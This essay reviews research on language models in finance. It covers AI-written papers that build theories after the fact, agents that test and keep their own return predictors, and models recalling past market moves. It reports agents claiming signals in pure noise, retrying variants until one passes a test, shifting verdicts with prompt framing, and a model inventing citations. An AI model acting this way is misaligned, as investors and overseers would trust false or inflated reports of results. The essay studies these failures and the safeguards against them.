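Language models can produce explanations quickly and in large numbers. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, mined more than 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns and kept 95 that passed a strict set of tests, including comparisons with over 200 known predictors. They then had a language model write several complete academic papers about each signal, each with a different theoretical justification. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the model was Claude Opus 4.1, and it wrote four papers per signal, or 380 in all. The process took about 12 hours.

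Each paper had an introduction, results and citations to support its theory. An earlier version, Novy-Marx and Velikov's *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), reports that the model occasionally invented citations. Developing a theory to fit a known result is called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. People did this long before language models, but a person needs weeks to build a respectable theory around a finding, and few would build four for the same finding.

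A convincing explanation is evidence only if it is harder to write for a false mechanism than for a true one. Suppose that one in five proposed mechanisms is true, and that a model can write a convincing account of 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. The probability that a convincing account is true is then

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 21%

The reader started at 20%, so she has learned almost nothing from the quality of the account.

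Some of the 380 explanations may still be true. The signals had passed demanding tests, so many of them may well have real causes, and one of the four papers on a signal may have found the right one. Some explanations of the same signal may also be true together, because a share can be both risky and underpriced. Novy-Marx and Velikov set out to show how easily a model can produce such papers, and didn't try to establish which theories were correct.

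Later returns on the signal can't settle that either, since all four papers explain the same pattern and its continuation would support them equally. An investor has to look for a prediction on which the explanations differ, as with the two accounts of the shop's email. If the shares pay more because they are risky, they should do especially badly in recessions. If investors have underestimated the companies, much of the gain should come when the companies report their earnings.

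### Letting agents propose and a fixed test decide

Investment firms can benefit from a model's ideas without trusting its explanations. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, counted about 25 systems in which language-model agents search for return predictors. In every one they examined, the same agent suggested predictors, tested them and decided which to keep. Such an agent can keep submitting variations until one passes. If each worthless predictor has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass.

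Qu and colleagues let the agent suggest predictors but gave the decision to a statistical program that it could not change. The program works like a series of bets:

1. The agent submits a predictor. Only the days after submission count, so nothing it learned from earlier data can affect the score.
2. The predictor starts with a capital of 1. Before each day's result, the program decides what fraction of the capital to stake on the predictor.
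3. The result is the correlation between the predictor's ranking of 500 shares and the ranking of their returns that day. The program multiplies the capital by 1 + (stake × correlation).
4. The predictor enters the portfolio if its capital passes a bar that allows for the number of predictors submitted.
5. A second bet then runs against the predictor, which leaves the portfolio when there is enough evidence that its advantage no longer covers trading costs.

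If half the capital is bet each day, a correlation of 0.04 turns capital of 1 into 1.02, and a correlation of −0.04 turns it into 0.98. A good predictor's correlation averages only 0.02 or 0.03. With a correlation of 0.03 every day, the capital would take about 200 trading days to grow from 1 to 20. A worthless predictor's capital isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if someone checks every day. An ordinary test loses that guarantee if the person running it stops at the first good result.

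Qu and colleagues compared this program with three leaky versions that copied common shortcuts, using about ten years of Chinese share prices. They called a predictor substandard if its later advantage was too small to cover trading costs. The fixed test admitted about 12 substandard predictors per run. The leaky versions admitted 86 to 196 when a simple script suggested the predictors and 37 to 78 when a language model did.

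Those counts make the fixed test look better than it is, because they include days before it had reached a decision. When Qu and colleagues counted only the days after admission, the fixed test admitted 5 to 11 times fewer substandard predictors than the leaky tests with the script, and 2.6 to 4.9 times fewer with the language model. The language model found more good predictors than the script did, but it was no more reliable than a basic program that favoured the kinds of predictor that had recently succeeded.

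The fixed test took about 500 trading days, or roughly two years, to admit a good predictor, and the resulting portfolio earned less for its risk than one built without the test. A simpler rule, which waited 500 days and then ran an ordinary test corrected for the number of attempts, produced a better portfolio. It made nearly as few errors as the fixed test when predictors were clearly good or bad, but was four times less accurate when many had small advantages.

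None of these tests uses the agent's explanation, so a predictor can pass even if that explanation is wrong.

### Agents that judge their own findings

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents the final decision in analysing simulated returns with eight candidate predictors. In 110 samples, none of the candidates was related to returns, yet the agents reported in 16% to 44% of these samples that their forecasts would beat the historical average. A standard test found a signal in 8% of them.

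Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis that there was no signal at the 5% level, allowing for everything they had tried. The table shows how often they reported success with and without this instruction. In the samples that contained a signal, the signal accounted for 1% of the variation in returns.

| Agent | No signal | No signal, with 5% rule | Signal | Signal, with 5% rule |
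|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence removed nearly all the false discoveries and many of the real ones. The two GPT models reported so few signals that they missed most of the real ones. Liu also adjusted the standard test to make as many false discoveries as the agents made without the rule. In that comparison, none of these three agents was clearly better than the test at finding real signals.

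A remark about earlier research also changed the verdicts. On identical data, Terra reported success in 87% of samples when the instructions said that prior research pointed to a genuine signal, and in 34% when they said that success was very unlikely.

In Zhang's *Hard to Fool* (2026), the model again only makes suggestions. Fixed code tests them on three successive periods and can open the last one only once. One suggested rule was to sell a kind of insurance against falls in technology shares on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio, which is average return relative to volatility, was high in the first two periods, at 2.94 and 3.34, but only 0.26 in the last, and the code rejected the rule.

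Zhang also reports two cases in which a plausible explanation would have misled an investor. In one, rules to buy a fund after a 20-day fall and after a 20-day rise both passed the first stage. A model could generate an explanation for each, a rebound from panic for the first and momentum for the second, but both rules had mostly benefited from owning shares while the market rose. Every rule that reached the second stage failed it.

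The other case was a similar insurance trade on the wider American market. Staying out on the day after a large market move made the results worse, even though it seems sensible to avoid trading when prices are unsettled. The big losses came on the first day of a shock, which usually followed a calm day. By the next day, the insurance was expensive enough to be worth selling.

### When the model remembers the market

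A model can also do well on a test of past returns by recalling them from its training data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual American shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

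A trading agent with that memory could sell technology shares in a simulated 2022 and explain that rising interest rates reduce the value of distant profits. The forecast would be right and the mechanism plausible, but the model might have made up the explanation to fit an outcome it remembered. An evaluator could not tell this from the profit or the explanation.

Wang reduces the problem by replacing company names and dates with codes, and by separately scoring the periods before and after training ended. News data can also leak future information into the test. A rule that traded on company headlines earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because many of the headlines had come out after that day's market close. With the correct publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Across 91 runs with six models, no agent earned a statistically significant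 return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain.

Companies that test a model on their own history face a milder version of this problem. The model's training data doesn't include their sales records, but it does cover the pandemic that closed shops in 2020. The model could "forecast" the fall in sales and sensibly explain it by customers staying at home, without being any better at forecasting next year. The company should repeat the test on months after the training data ended, even if that leaves only a few months to score.
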